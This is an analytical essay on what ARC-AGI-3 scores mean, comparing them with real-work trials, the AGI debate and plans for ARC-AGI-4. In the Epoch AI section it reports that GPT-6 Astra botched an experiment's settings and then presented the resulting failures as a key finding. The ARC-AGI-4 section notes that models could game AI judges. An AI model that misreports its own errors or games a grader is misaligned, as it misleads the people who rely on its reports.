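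This is a good defence of the selection, but it also limits what the scores mean. A launch score below 1% doesn't show how far AI is behind people in general, because the tasks are not a fair sample of what people and AI can do. A score near 100% shows only that AI has closed one gap, and others may remain.

A later rise is more informative, because the tasks stay largely the same while the models change. Suppose a new model in the invented example can do 100 of the 400 types of task that the old model could not, bringing its total to 700. If those gains are spread evenly, 60 of them fall among the 240 types in the benchmark. The score then rises from 0% to 25%, while the share of all task types the model can do rises only from 60% to 70%. The improvement is real, but the benchmark makes it look two and a half times as large. The exaggeration would be greater if developers concentrated on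 the benchmark's tasks.

Chollet told Fast Company in spring 2026 that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The example supports him on the direction of the change but not on its size.

### Performance at work

In its launch announcement for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize (2026) also makes the stronger claim that the earlier versions "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs". According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026), a summary of a technology broadcast, co-founder Mike Knoop argued that the tests identify gaps in ability before those abilities become economically useful.

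His examples are reasoning models, which broke through on ARC-AGI-1, and the coding agents of late 2025, which appeared around the time that scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose sharply. These are only two cases, and in both the score rose as the new ability arrived, so it confirmed the breakthrough but gave little advance warning. According to the digest, a high score on ARC-AGI-3 should signal that agents can work effectively in open-ended, unfamiliar areas. Results from real work can now test this prediction.

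In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to automate some of its own work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but Epoch AI would hand over a task only if a model met all of them.

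The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. When Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In ARC-AGI-3, a player with a wrong theory usually can't finish the level, but Astra could finish this experiment without any sign that it had made a mistake.

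Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which ARC Prize lists at 100% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can therefore get a perfect score on the games and still not meet the standard expected of an employee.

The trial covers only a few kinds of work at one organization, and its all-or-nothing standard hides partial success. Epoch AI also removed a chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The moving-target objection applies here, because if an organization drops the tasks that AI can do, AI will fail the rest almost by definition. The mistakes in the remaining tasks are still real, but the trial can't show what share of Epoch AI's work models could take over.

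The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Its evaluators judge whether AI agents complete each of 240 paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In mid-2026, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that the best result had risen from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months, with Fable 5 in the lead. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects despite scoring only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, so a very low score on the games did not mean that a model was useless for paid work.

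Progress looks much more dramatic on ARC-AGI-3 than in OpenAI's internal figures, though both show substantial gains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Over roughly the same months, the best ARC-AGI-3 score on the Standard harness rose from below 1% to 62.7%. OpenAI's figures are its own estimates, and they vary greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

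Other evaluations of the Astra models are also uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics, but 164 on the software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but it points to a difference between working out a game's goal and working out a user's. In ARC-AGI-3 the goal is hidden but fixed, and the game confirms it when the player succeeds. A user's goal may be vague, and the user may not notice a misunderstanding until much later.

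The prediction in the digest has therefore proved only partly correct. Agents became much better at real work in the year that ARC-AGI-3 scores rose, but they reached near-perfect scores before they could do open-ended work reliably.

### Is Astra AGI?

Well before Astra, people were saying that AGI had arrived. Semafor noted in spring 2026 that the physicist who invented the term and the chief executive of Nvidia had recently said AGI was already here. At the time, every frontier model tested on ARC-AGI-3 scored below 1%.

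When Astra launched in September, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that "Greg says AGI is here". It gave no surname, but this was probably Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, since the same sentence mentions OpenAI's research goals. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize was more careful, saying in a statement that OpenAI published with its launch announcement that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

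ARC Prize described Astra as a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do and as meaningful progress towards generalization, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It added that it had warned at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any human skill. Such a system should do well in these games, but doing well in them does not show that a system can acquire other skills.

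The games are less relevant if AGI is defined differently. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. By this standard, Mollick considers Anthropic's Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He calls it "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

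A system that had learned thousands of professional tasks from huge amounts of data, but learned new ones slowly, could meet Mollick's definition and fail ARC Prize's. ARC-AGI-3 is useful for detecting that slow learning, but it can't show whether a model does expert work well. Epoch AI's trial and the Remote Labor Index come closer to measuring that.

### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize says in its analysis of Astra that it is exploring how the next generation of benchmarks could evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones.

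Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* reports that ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 for release in the first quarter of 2027, and that it targets an "invention gap" in tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. The date and the phrase come only from this article, but the general aim matches ARC Prize's own account. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, also describe the planned benchmark as a test of open-ended innovation.

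Such a test could address the objection that ARC-AGI-3 has only closed goals, but it would be harder to score. Software can check whether a player has reached a win condition, but judging an invention means deciding whether it is new and good. Human judges would make the test slow and expensive, and if an AI system judges instead, models may learn to produce whatever it scores highly, even if the inventions aren't good. The Remote Labor Index has already had a version of this problem, with AI judges giving GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human evaluators did.

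Comparing AI with humans could be difficult too. ARC-AGI-3 includes an environment if two out of about ten members of the public can finish it. If few people can produce an original idea in a 90-minute session, ARC Prize will have to choose easier forms of invention, give people more time or compare AI with experts. Using experts would mean giving up the argument behind the series so far, that ordinary people can do something AI cannot.
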